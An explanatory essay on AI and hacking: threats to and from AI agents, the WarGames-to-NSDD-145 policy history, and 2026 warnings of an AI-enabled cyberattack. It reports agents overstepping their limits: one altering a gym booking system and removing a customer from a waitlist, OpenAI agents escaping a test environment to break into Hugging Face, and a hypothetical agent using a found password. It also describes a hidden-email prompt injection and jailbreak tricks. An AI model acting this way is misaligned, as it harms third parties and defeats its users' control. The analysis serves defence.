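# Protecting AI systems from hackers, and how films and governments have pictured the threat

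## What it means to hack an AI system, or to hack with one

Hacking a computer system means getting into it, or making it do something, without its owner's permission. An AI system is software, so hackers can attack it as they attack other software, and also in a few new ways. The better AI models can read and write code, and hackers use them to attack other people's computers. News coverage tends to treat both kinds of hacking as one subject, although the victims and remedies differ.

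### Models, weights and agents

The AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are very large files of numbers, called model weights. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until it predicts the next word well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, such as help with writing a computer virus. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model, so if someone steals a copy, the developer cannot monitor how they use it or switch it off. Some developers choose to give the file away, and these models are called open-weight models. Customers of other developers have no access to the weights and instead use an account to send text to the developer's computers and receive text back.

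An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so unlike a chatbot, it can act as well as answer. The model still only produces text, but a program around it looks in that text for requests such as "search the inbox for invoices from March", carries them out, adds the results to what the model reads next, and repeats the cycle until the task is done. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists an agent's usual parts as a language model, external tools and data sources, a memory and a planning routine. Some agents can also start other agents to handle pieces of a job.

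Older AI systems mostly produced information for a person to review, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted in July, whereas agents make decisions and enter company systems with little human intervention. A chatbot's bad answer usually does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent may act on a bad answer without anyone checking it first.

### One company and three kinds of victim

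Calder Freight, a company invented for this example, has forty employees who arrange shipping for other firms. It rents a model from a large developer and has connected it to the office inbox. The resulting agent sorts the morning's mail, drafts replies, looks up shipments in the booking system and prepares invoices for payment.

A thief might go after the AI itself. The most ambitious approach is to copy the model's weights from the developer's computers. The developer then loses something it spent a great deal of money to make, though Calder may notice nothing. A simpler approach is to use someone else's access. Calder's software identifies itself to the developer with a key, a sort of long password. If an employee pastes that key into a public file, strangers can run the model and Calder gets the bill. (This is called LLMjacking, from "large language model".) Access can leak even when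 a developer tightly restricts it. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, held its model Mythos Preview back from general release while it studied the model's hacking abilities. The Week's *AI arms race* reports that Anthropic then had to investigate how a group of users had gained unauthorised access to the model through an outside vendor's systems; it does not report that they copied the weights.

In another crime, prompt injection, the victim is the user, here Calder. An outsider sends Calder what looks like a routine enquiry about freight rates. Further down, in white type on a white background, the outsider has added an instruction for any AI that reads the message to find the latest bank statements in the mailbox and send them to a given address. If the agent obeys, the outsider gets Calder's documents without having to guess a password. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) contains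 nearly the same example, in which a user tells an agent to deal with the overnight email and it ends up sharing the user's bank statements. The Australian guidance has a version in which a phishing email leads an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software.

The remaining victims are third parties. A criminal might ask a model to find a way into Calder's booking server, write the malicious program and perhaps run it, and Calder would be just as exposed if it didn't use AI at all. The best-known real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the hackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the hackers compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. The model ran the commands itself, whereas earlier hackers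 had mostly asked models for advice or code.

One of these crimes can enable another. A thief could use a key stolen from Calder to pay for an attack on Calder's customers, and an intruder could first get in through a hidden instruction in an email.

### How an intrusion proceeds

Most break-ins follow a similar course, with or without AI. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a primer from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, divides it into survey, delivery, breach and "affect", the stage when attackers do what they came to do. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consultancy Booz Allen, lists seven stages, mainly because it divides what an intruder does once inside into several stages.

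At Calder the attacker would begin by reading staff profiles on LinkedIn to learn who runs the accounts department, and by scanning the company's internet-facing machines to see which programs they run. The attacker might then get in through an email to the accounts department with a malicious attachment, or by directly attacking an out-of-date server. Either way, the attacker now controls one computer, probably one of little value to them. So they look for stored passwords, try to gain an administrator's rights, and move to other machines on the same network, which security people call lateral movement. The theft or damage comes only after this, and might mean copying customer contracts, redirecting a payment or wiping the booking system. Capable intruders remove their traces before they leave, while others keep a way back in, for themselves or for a buyer.

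An attack can fail at any of these points, so it matters which of them AI helps with. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malicious software and only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, so in this sample "using AI to hack" most often meant preparation. The sample includes only people whom one developer caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so it is a poor guide to hackers in general.

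An agent gives intruders another way in. In one scenario from the Australian guidance, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and grants it wide access to the finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments, and these actions appear in the logs as the normal work of a trusted agent.

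A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could abuse, and an exploit is a working way to abuse it, often a short program. A patch is the software maker's fix, and a zero-day is a flaw that attackers abuse before a patch exists. The NCSC uses "vulnerability" more broadly, to include users' mistakes, such as a guessable password, and features that work as designed, such as the small programs inside Microsoft Office documents.

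Zero-days were selling for hundreds of thousands of pounds when the NCSC wrote its primer. Once a flaw becomes public, however, other people build reusable tools to exploit it, sometimes within days, and attackers of modest skill can then use those tools on anyone who has not installed the patch. Much of the argument about AI and hacking concerns the period before people install the patch, because a model that finds flaws or writes exploits faster can help whichever side uses it first.

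### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Prompt injection and jailbreaking both get a model to do something it should not, and people mix them up. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) remarked that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking.

In a jailbreak, the user words a request to trick the model into giving help its developer trained it to refuse. Tangermann recounts in *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic's New Hacker AI* that the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign did this by pretending to work for legitimate cybersecurity organisations. The lie was plausible because companies do pay security firms to try to break into their systems. The same request can therefore come from an honest professional or a spy, and the wording alone is not enough to distinguish them.

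In prompt injection, an outsider deceives the model, and the user is usually the victim. OpenAI describes the attacker as a third party, "not the user and not the AI", and compares the technique to phishing. Prompt injection works because the model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as a single text, with no firm boundary between instructions and material to read.

Asking who does the deceiving sorts most cases correctly, but not all. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the jailbreaker as "typically" the user, but also describes a direct form of prompt injection, in which the attacker types straight into the system to override its developer's instructions. Suppose Calder put a chat window on its website and told the model never to reveal other customers' rates. A visitor who talked the model out of that rule would be carrying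 out a prompt injection as its user.

*SoK* (2026), a systematic study of injection attacks, gives a stricter definition. It defines a jailbreak by its goal, which is to extract content that the model's safety training forbids. It defines an injection by its method, which is to override the instructions of the application or the user with the attacker's text. If there are no such instructions to override, the text is not an injection, however it is phrased. The two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. An email that made Calder's agent write a virus would be both. The email about the bank statements is only an injection, because forwarding documents is ordinary office work that no developer would train a model to refuse. A developer can therefore make its model much better at refusing dangerous requests and still leave Calder's mailbox about as exposed as before.

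### Misuse, and break-ins that nobody ordered

In all these cases a person wanted the harm, but an agent can also hack in the course of a legitimate task. The Australian press reported a small case in August 2026. An AI assistant asked to book gym classes altered the booking system to reserve them further ahead than the rules allowed, and took another customer off a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this and the agent could not undo it, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). This is called specification gaming, which means that the system meets the letter of its goal in a way its user did not intend. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which switches off security updates because they require a restart.

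Calder's agent might do something similar. If it were told to get a container onto Friday's ship, it could find a password for the port's scheduling system in an old email, log in and move the container up the queue. That would be an intrusion, even though nobody at Calder intended one.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. According to Booz Allen, an AI model discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and intruded on another company's live network. Booz Allen places the break-in on a progression between the 2025 espionage campaign and a suspected Chinese operation against an Asian country's government organisations in August 2026. That progression is reasonable as a ranking of technical skill, but it leaves out who chose the targets. People chose them in the espionage campaign, whereas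 nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

The word "autonomous" probably causes much of the confusion. It describes how many steps an AI takes without help, not whether anyone asked for the attack. The espionage campaign was highly autonomous, but people launched it deliberately.

Official assessments usually distinguish deliberate attacks from unintended AI behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies cyberattacks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, and the Australian guidance also treats unintended behaviour separately from malicious exploitation. A developer can close a hacker's account and the police can look for the hacker, but neither measure helps against an agent whose user meant no harm. That problem requires better testing and limits on what the agent can access.

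### What people disagree about

People disagree about how much AI changes hacking. In August 2026, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, technology firms and other companies (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026). Others expect AI mainly to speed up attacks that were already common. The accounts that Anthropic banned provide some evidence for both views. Most of their holders wanted help with preparation, which is familiar work done faster. But the share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher, on its own scale, rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

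The other dispute is whether anyone can make AI systems safe enough to rely on. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix. He contrasts it with SQL injection, an older trick for slipping commands into a website's database, which programmers learned to prevent. He advises limiting the damage an injected model could do, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is too great. OpenAI also calls prompt injection a "long-term AI security challenge", but it is building agents for email and shopping and hopes to make them as trustworthy as a security-minded colleague. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

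## How films about hacking reached presidents and lawmakers

American politicians were arguing about hackers decades before anyone built an AI agent, and a popular account traces their interest to a film. In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* and asked his top general whether somebody could break into the military's computers. Fifteen months later he signed a national policy on computer security, and Congress passed its first computer crime law that autumn. In 2023 a similar story linked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI to a *Mission: Impossible* film. Both presidents did watch the films, but it is harder to establish whether the films had much influence on the policies. In Reagan's case, much of the answer depends on one journalist's reporting.

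### The screenwriters' research

In *WarGames*, a teenager played by Matthew Broderick searches for other people's computers with a modem, a device that sends data down a phone line. It dials one number after another until a computer answers. One of the computers he reaches belongs to NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and runs an AI program that simulates nuclear wars. The boy mistakes the program for a new computer game, and the simulated war he starts nearly sets off a real one.

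Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, who wrote the script, had heard about the dialling trick from a hacker. They doubted that the military would leave such a computer on a public phone line. Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, that they asked Willis Ware, who headed computer science at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the Air Force. Ware had warned in 1967 that once people could use a computer from a distance, an intruder who got into one part of a network could roam through the rest. He had also helped design NORAD's software. He told the writers that the NORAD computer was supposed to be closed to outsiders, but that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a connection open. Lasker gives much the same account in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*.

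So an expert had approved the part of the plot that the writers themselves found hard to believe. Ware knew more than he could tell them, because he also advised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. The writers also had help from David Scott Lewis, a hacker who described his own exploits and says the hero is mostly modelled on him, and from the general in charge at NORAD, who invited them for a drink after a tour. The general liked their message that humans should stay in control of nuclear weapons.

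### Reagan's question and the directive

Lasker also got the film to the president. The Reagans had often come to his parents' dinner parties when he was a child. Shortly before the release, he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on the Santa Monica freeway, and the next day he rang her office to arrange a screening. The Reagans watched the film at Camp David, the presidential retreat, on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened.

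The Reagans' viewing of *WarGames* is well documented. The War Zone's *War Games the film that inspired Reagan to take cybersecurity seriously* bases the date on the Reagan Library's list of films the couple saw, and Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was there, described the evening to MEL Magazine. He remembered that Nancy Reagan was the first to ask, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor said it could and that he had done it himself, referring to the scene in which the boy uses the ring from a drinks can to work a payphone.

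Kaplan is the main source for what happened next. The following Wednesday, Reagan met cabinet secretaries, military advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss a new nuclear missile and arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his notes, described the film's plot at some length, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could happen. Vessey said he would look into it. The question went to Donald Latham, a former NSA official who was now the Pentagon's liaison with the agency, and a week later Vessey returned with the answer that "the problem is much worse than you think." According to Kaplan, this exchange set off a string of memos, working groups and studies that led to National Security Decision Directive 145, or NSDD-145, which Latham drafted and Reagan signed on 17 September 1984.

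Reagan's 1984 directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, ordered agencies to secure every system that handled classified information, by whatever means necessary. They also had to protect sensitive but unclassified government information in proportion to the threat. The directive set up a steering group of senior officials under the national security adviser and, beneath it, a larger committee chaired by the holder of Latham's post. It made the director of the NSA "National Manager", with authority to test government systems for weaknesses and to approve all security standards and equipment.

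The directive's wording is slightly narrower than Kaplan's account, which says it put the NSA in charge of securing every computer server and network in the United States. The power to examine systems covered the government's own, and officials were to encourage, advise and sometimes assist private companies. But the directive's phrase "all standards" is broad, and officials were also told to identify privately held information whose loss could harm national security, so civil libertarians had reason to worry about where it would lead. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected to giving this role to an agency whose charter limited it to spying on foreigners, and wrote a bill to take the role away.

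The new arrangements operated for a while. In October 1986, officials issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* under the directive. Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which left the NSA responsible only for military computers, as Kalat describes in *Nervous System*, a column on the history of technology and law.

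### What the White House was already doing

If the film caused the directive, work on it should have started after June 1983. The surviving papers suggest that it did, but they contain nothing about whether the film was a reason for starting.

The most useful of them is a cover note that a CIA official attached on 7 September 1983 to the White House's early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The official described the project as a rewrite of a directive on protecting telecommunications that President Jimmy Carter had issued in November 1977. Ken de Graffenreid, a member of the National Security Council staff, had assembled a small working group, which first met on 29 August and received a draft that the NSA had already prepared. The official didn't mention *WarGames* or give a reason for the rewrite in the note.

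The dates fit Kaplan's account reasonably well. The group met about eleven weeks after Vessey's answer, a plausible time for a president's question to pass through the bureaucracy. On 13 June, in the week between the question and the answer, the White House had issued another directive, the *National Security Telecommunications Policy* (1983), on keeping communications working in a nuclear war. That directive expressly left Carter's 1977 directive unchanged, but by the end of August somebody had decided that the 1977 directive needed replacing.

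But the same papers are also consistent with a more routine explanation. The June directive had just replaced one of Carter's telecommunications policies, and the administration may simply have moved on to the next. The NSA also had its own reasons to want a new policy. According to Kaplan himself, the agency had set up a Computer Security Center towards the end of Carter's presidency because officials knew how deeply they had penetrated Soviet communications and feared the same could be done to them. *Notes on the Evolution of Computer Security Policy in the US Government* (Warner, 2015) begins its account in 1965. Real teenage hackers were another source of alarm that summer, and their arrests made the news in July.

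The film might best explain the policy's wider scope. Carter's 1977 directive dealt with telecommunications. The CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24* compares the new draft with that directive and notes that the draft extended the policy to all automated systems, including word processors. A president who had just watched a film about a boy breaking into a computer might well have wanted that change, but so might anyone who had listened to Ware over the previous sixteen years.

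The film does not help explain the argument about power that took place between the first draft and the signature. The September cover note already called the NSA's proposed role controversial. In April 1984 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency urged the Secretary of Defense not to accept what was supposed to be the final draft. An internal memo from the CIA (1984) complained that the draft confused who controlled which budgets, threatened the CIA director's authority over dealings with foreign governments, and left its later aims "completely open to the imagination". Reagan signed it five months later. By then the drafters had dropped a passage in the 1983 version that would have protected information bearing on the rights of American citizens, but had kept the tests about national security.

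Most retellings add little independent support. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) cites Kaplan for Reagan's question and Vessey's reply, and so does Kalat's column. For the meeting itself, MEL Magazine prints extracts from Kaplan's book instead of an eyewitness account. Weinberg confirms that Reagan mentioned the film to members of Congress afterwards, but he remembers it as a film about nuclear weapons. He also denies that any film changed Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. He was not talking about computer security, so he doesn't directly contradict Kaplan, but his memory of the film suggests that people who watched it that evening came away with different worries.

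Kaplan's sequence is therefore credible, though the link between Vessey's answer and the working group is its weakest point. The film probably hastened a revision that the NSA wanted anyway, but the evidence doesn't show that the directive depended on the film.

### The 414s and the first computer crime laws

Congress had been considering computer crime bills for six years when *WarGames* opened. *Computer Crime* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1986), a chapter of a report by Congress's technical advisers, gives the history. In 1976 government auditors counted 69 computer-related crimes against federal programmes, with losses of more than $2 million. Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a bill the following year. It failed in two successive Congresses, partly because members thought it gave the federal government too much of the states' work. Representative Bill Nelson, who had helped to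 pass a computer crime law in Florida, introduced a modified version in 1981.

Until 1983, the public could not picture the culprits these bills were aimed at. That changed with the 414s, young computer enthusiasts in Milwaukee who named themselves after the local telephone area code. Kalat's *Nervous System* dates one of their intrusions into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons research centre, to 9 May 1983, more than three weeks before *WarGames* reached cinemas. An employee working from home exchanged messages with a stranger, logged in as "DEMO", who asked what games the computer had. The group needed little skill. Many administrators had never changed the passwords printed in the instruction manual, and at the Sloan-Kettering cancer centre in New York the username and password were both "test".

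The intruders borrowed details from the film, although it did not start these break-ins. The Harvard Crimson (1984) reported that those at Sloan-Kettering set the computer to accept the password "Joshua", as in *WarGames*, and made another machine offer a game of chess to "Dr. Falken", a character in the film.

Accounts of the harm at Sloan-Kettering vary widely. The Harvard Crimson reported 80 intrusions and at least two complete shutdowns of the system for planning patients' treatment. Kalat puts the damage at about $1,500, after the 414s accidentally deleted payment records while trying to erase the traces of their visit. The hospital called the FBI, whose agents left a *Star Trek* game on the computer and traced the boys when they came back to play it. Prosecutors then had trouble finding a law the boys had clearly broken.

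One of the group, the seventeen-year-old Neal Patrick, testified to a House subcommittee on 26 September 1983. The next witnesses included the security chief from Los Alamos, who compared breaking into a computer to joyriding in a stolen car. Ware, who had vouched for the film's plot, testified on 24 October. He warned that better safeguards would bring more sophisticated attacks, and that no organisation could deal with computer security once and forget it. The subcommittee's chairman, Dan Glickman, complained that some computer owners had not done even "the electronic equivalent of locking the door".

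Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees showed clips from *WarGames* at key hearings, and that the film was described as a realistic depiction of the threat they were legislating against. New America also reports that clips were shown. Any lawmakers who treated the film as realistic had some reason to, since Ware had checked its method of entry and hackers did use automatic dialling. But the accuracy of those details does not show that the film was realistic about the missiles.

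In the House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials' *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), Glickman and colleagues concluded from the hearings that the greatest threat came from staff authorised to use the computers, despite the media's attention to hackers. They also credited press reports about the 414s with exposing the weakness of some systems. They recommended a national commission, a central authority for computer security, more training and stricter vetting of federal workers. Congress's auditors, the GAO, later judged Reagan's directive to be broadly in line with this advice in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985).

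The criminal law came from a different subcommittee, chaired by William Hughes. Congress considered at least ten measures on computer crime in 1983 and 1984, and in the last hours of the session it passed Hughes's bill as the Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984. Hughes had based the bill on trespass. It made unauthorised access to classified information in a computer a felony, and unauthorised access to the records of financial institutions or to government computers a misdemeanour. To get the bill through the Senate, negotiators cut two sections that would have protected many more private companies by covering frauds and losses of $5,000 or more affecting interstate commerce.

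Two years later, Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main American law against hacking. It extended the 1984 law to crimes involving computers in more than one state and made it an offence to alter or destroy data. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), cited an American Bar Association survey in which more than half of 283 respondents had suffered some computer crime. It also discussed the 414s, who had been able to reach the radiation records of 6,000 cancer patients and could have changed their doses. The senators did not claim that anyone had done so, but they added damage to medical records that endangered a patient's care to the list of crimes, very probably because of the Sloan-Kettering break-in.

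The committee's history of the problem mentions the 414s but not *WarGames*. The film and the break-ins had reached the public in the same summer, and nobody can now say how many votes each influenced. The reasons the senators gave suggest that the break-ins mattered more.

### The case that hackers were a distraction

In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment objected that people frequently blew the hacker issue "out of proportion", and that dishonest or disgruntled employees were a far greater risk. Nearly all computer and security experts agreed. An employee in the accounts department, unlike an outsider, already had a password and knew where the money was.

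The analysts had also looked at the damage figures. Reports of a break-in often put the cost at many thousands of dollars, but that total might include bad publicity or the installation of security that the owner should already have had. In many cases the intruders had done little harm, and simple precautions such as better passwords or a modem that hung up and called back an approved number would have stopped them. The analysts thought that owners who had neglected these precautions were partly to blame.

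The FBI's specialists had a similar impression. Help Net Security's *The FBI fights computer crime*, a reprint of an article from the period, reports that they saw no big increase in computer crime, although *WarGames* and the arrests of the 414s had stirred up the press. But the bureau had only just begun to keep statistics, and its specialists were relying on a gut feeling. The Office of Technology Assessment also acknowledged that reliable figures were scarce. Companies often kept quiet about crimes by their own staff, so nobody could count those properly either. The judgement that insiders were the bigger threat rested on investigators' experience, which is decent evidence for 1986, rather than on measurement.

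The analysts also warned Congress about outsiders. They saw signs that some hackers were doing more harm and that organised crime was taking an interest, and they expected the danger to grow as telephone lines connected more computers. Their estimate described a time when most computers were still hard to reach from outside, and that later changed.

Their complaint about attention is still persuasive, because the laws of those years did concentrate on intruders. When the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote the 1986 offence of trespass into government computers, it deliberately left out federal employees who looked at files in their own department that they had no right to see, preferring to let their employers discipline them. The committee had sensible reasons, such as protecting whistleblowers and people who opened the wrong file by accident. Still, Congress had heard repeatedly that insiders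 were the larger problem, and the new offence covered teenage hackers much better than government clerks.

### Biden and the Entity

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required leading developers to share the results of safety tests with the government. That day, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*, that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills the crew in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched it with Biden, said that if the president hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

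Reed said the president had more to worry about after the film than before it, but he did not connect the film with any part of the order. The popular story that the film inspired the order goes well beyond his account. He was also talking to reporters about a policy that the White House wanted people to notice, and mentioning a Tom Cruise film is a good way to get news coverage for a long order about technical standards.

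Boak and O'Brien describe months of preparation for the order, in which the film played a small part. Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, and so did his cabinet. In June, before the film opened in July, he told campaigners at a San Francisco hotel to take as long as they needed to explain their concerns. The order also built on voluntary safety commitments that the White House had secured from the big AI companies. The one priority the reporters trace to something Biden had seen or heard is the labelling of AI-generated material, which they attribute to fake images and cloned voices. Reed recalled that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had learned that three seconds of a recording were enough to copy someone's voice.

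This is a weaker case than Reagan's. Reagan is supposed to have asked a specific question because of a film, and an official answered it. Nobody has described Biden asking a question because of the Entity, or an official drafting something in response. The order would almost certainly have been issued in much the same form if he had not seen the film.

### What a film can add

Films are still relevant. Bankston would reply to a sceptic that Ware had been warning the Defense Department for years, and that the warning reached the top only after two screenwriters had turned it into a story. The managers of ARPANET, the military research network from which the internet grew, had seen his 1967 paper before their network opened. Kaplan recounts that the chief scientist begged not to have a security requirement added, and compared it to asking the Wright brothers to carry twenty passengers on their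 first flight. On this view, the film was useful because it brought a real weakness, already known to experts, to the attention of people who could order a remedy but had not been listening.

David Kirby, who studies scientists' work in cinema, calls this "the WarGames Effect". He told MEL Magazine that scientific advisers often help film-makers in the hope of frightening the public into supporting their cause. His examples are the disease experts who worked on *Contagion* and the advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, who wanted people to stop laughing at the idea of an asteroid hitting the Earth. Ware doesn't fit the pattern perfectly, since the writers approached him and he answered their questions without planning the effect.

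Lasker and Parkes may have influenced the government a second time with *Sneakers*, their 1992 thriller about a hacker whom criminals recruit to steal code-breaking technology. Kalat reports that Mike McConnell, then the director of the NSA, told his staff to see it, showed a print to senior officials and created the post of director of information warfare because of it. McConnell had been struggling to move the agency from intercepting radio signals to attacking and defending computer networks. The new post was a modest result, but the film's influence was more direct than in either president's case, because McConnell could make the decision himself.

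The defence works best for films about a security weakness that an expert can confirm. Vessey could ask Latham whether outsiders could get into military computers, and Latham knew. An official with the same question about the Entity would have had no comparable expert to ask, since nobody in 2023 had first-hand knowledge of an AI that sank submarines. A film also doesn't determine who answers the question or what they want in return. In 1983 the people with the answer worked for or with the NSA, and the remedy they drafted put the NSA in charge.

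## The case that AI brings a catastrophic cyberattack close

In 2026 the loudest warnings about hacking come from the companies that build AI. Some of their staff expect that within a year an attack will cut many people off from money, communications or electricity, and several former officials fear something similar. Measurements support much of their case, but not the date or scale of the attack.

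### What the companies are rehearsing

The news site Axios reported on 9 October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe (Curi 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). They anticipated "a large-scale event, most likely a cyberattack" that would shut off financial services, the internet, "or even power and water".

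Curi reports that the companies are practising for the politics of a cyberattack rather than for restoring the water supply. The planners expect a fight over blame, whether the attack begins with agents escaping from a company's test environment or with a criminal finding an unexpected use for an available model. They also assume that Democrats in Congress would move fast to shut AI down. Much of the effort goes into "racing to educate members of Congress", because the executives believe that regulation cannot pass now and want to shape what passes after an attack.

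The forecast of six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027, is the opinion of "many AI industry insiders". Curi does not name them or say how they arrived at it, and "a major event" could mean many things. The exercises are well attested. OpenAI confirmed that it runs such exercises but said that the scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

As an example of the damage one person can do, Curi cites a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations. A hacker from China allegedly used tools based on Chinese models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, and asked Claude Code where to sell it. Such a theft is serious, but far less harmful than a nationwide power cut.

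### The public warnings

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to its model Mythos Preview. It expected the model's hacking abilities to spread soon, and wrote that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", with attackers holding zero-days for nearly all the world's software. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects these quotations as examples of exaggeration, although it treats Mowshowitz's as more reasonable than the others. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, told Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that he worried AI would help adversaries get into sensitive systems faster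 and turn off the lights.

OpenAI's open letter of 27 August 2026, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, is milder. Its signatories predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. They urged every organisation to treat security as urgently as an incident already under way. They wanted security companies to test defences continuously against the best AI, governments to pay for the defence of essential services, and AI developers to provide access, money and practical help. TechInformed pointed out that the signatories set themselves no deadlines and pledged no money. OpenAI had published its full report on the Hugging Face break-in the day before the letter.

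The signatories thought that defenders could use the next few months to make computers "much more secure", and they did not predict a single attack that takes down a country's power or banking. Their signatures are therefore not evidence for the insiders' date.

Government figures had warned of the danger in June, when the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand called on organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities away from criminals. The same month Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a statement about Mythos and classified systems. Outsiders can do little to check a claim about secret networks, but the NSA could, because some of its staff had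 used the technology. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported on 24 June that parts of the agency had lost access to a newer Mythos model. Whether an AI can get into such a network depends on how much access it starts with and whether anyone is defending the network at the time. Without those details, Warner's statement should count for less than a published test.

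### The argument in steps

None of these people set out the whole argument in one place, but put together it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI models are rapidly getting better at breaking into computers.
2. Using them for this is getting cheaper.
3. Open-weight models reach the same level within months, and then nobody can monitor their use or take them back.
4. Organisations repair their systems more slowly than that.
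5. Many organisations depend on the same software and the same services, so one attack can hurt a great many of them.
6. Before the repairs are done, somebody will therefore cause a catastrophe, or an agent will cause one that nobody ordered.

Researchers have measured the gain in skill, the prices, and how long open-weight models take to catch up. Slow repairs and shared software are familiar problems but harder to measure, and the catastrophe itself is a forecast.

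### Rising skill and falling prices

The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks to measure AI models' hacking skill by how long a human would need for the tasks each model can complete. That time rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about three hours for the best models of early 2026. It doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period, but every 5.7 months from 2024 onwards. These results may understate the models' skill. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex read and write five times as much text on each task, its result rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

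GPT-5.3 Codex dates from February 2026. If the faster trend continued, the best models in December would manage tasks of about ten hours even on the smaller allowance. Some signs suggest progress was quicker. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, recorded some of its largest jumps ever in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

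AISI also compared prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, using tasks that both models in each pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. The saving was smaller at the top of the range, where Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These are advertised prices for computing, and a criminal has other expenses, but the computing for these tasks is clearly getting cheaper.

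### How soon anyone can download it

The insiders' timetable depends heavily on open-weight models, which a hacker can run at home without an account that a company could ban. Training a model to refuse gives only limited protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that simple tricks got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

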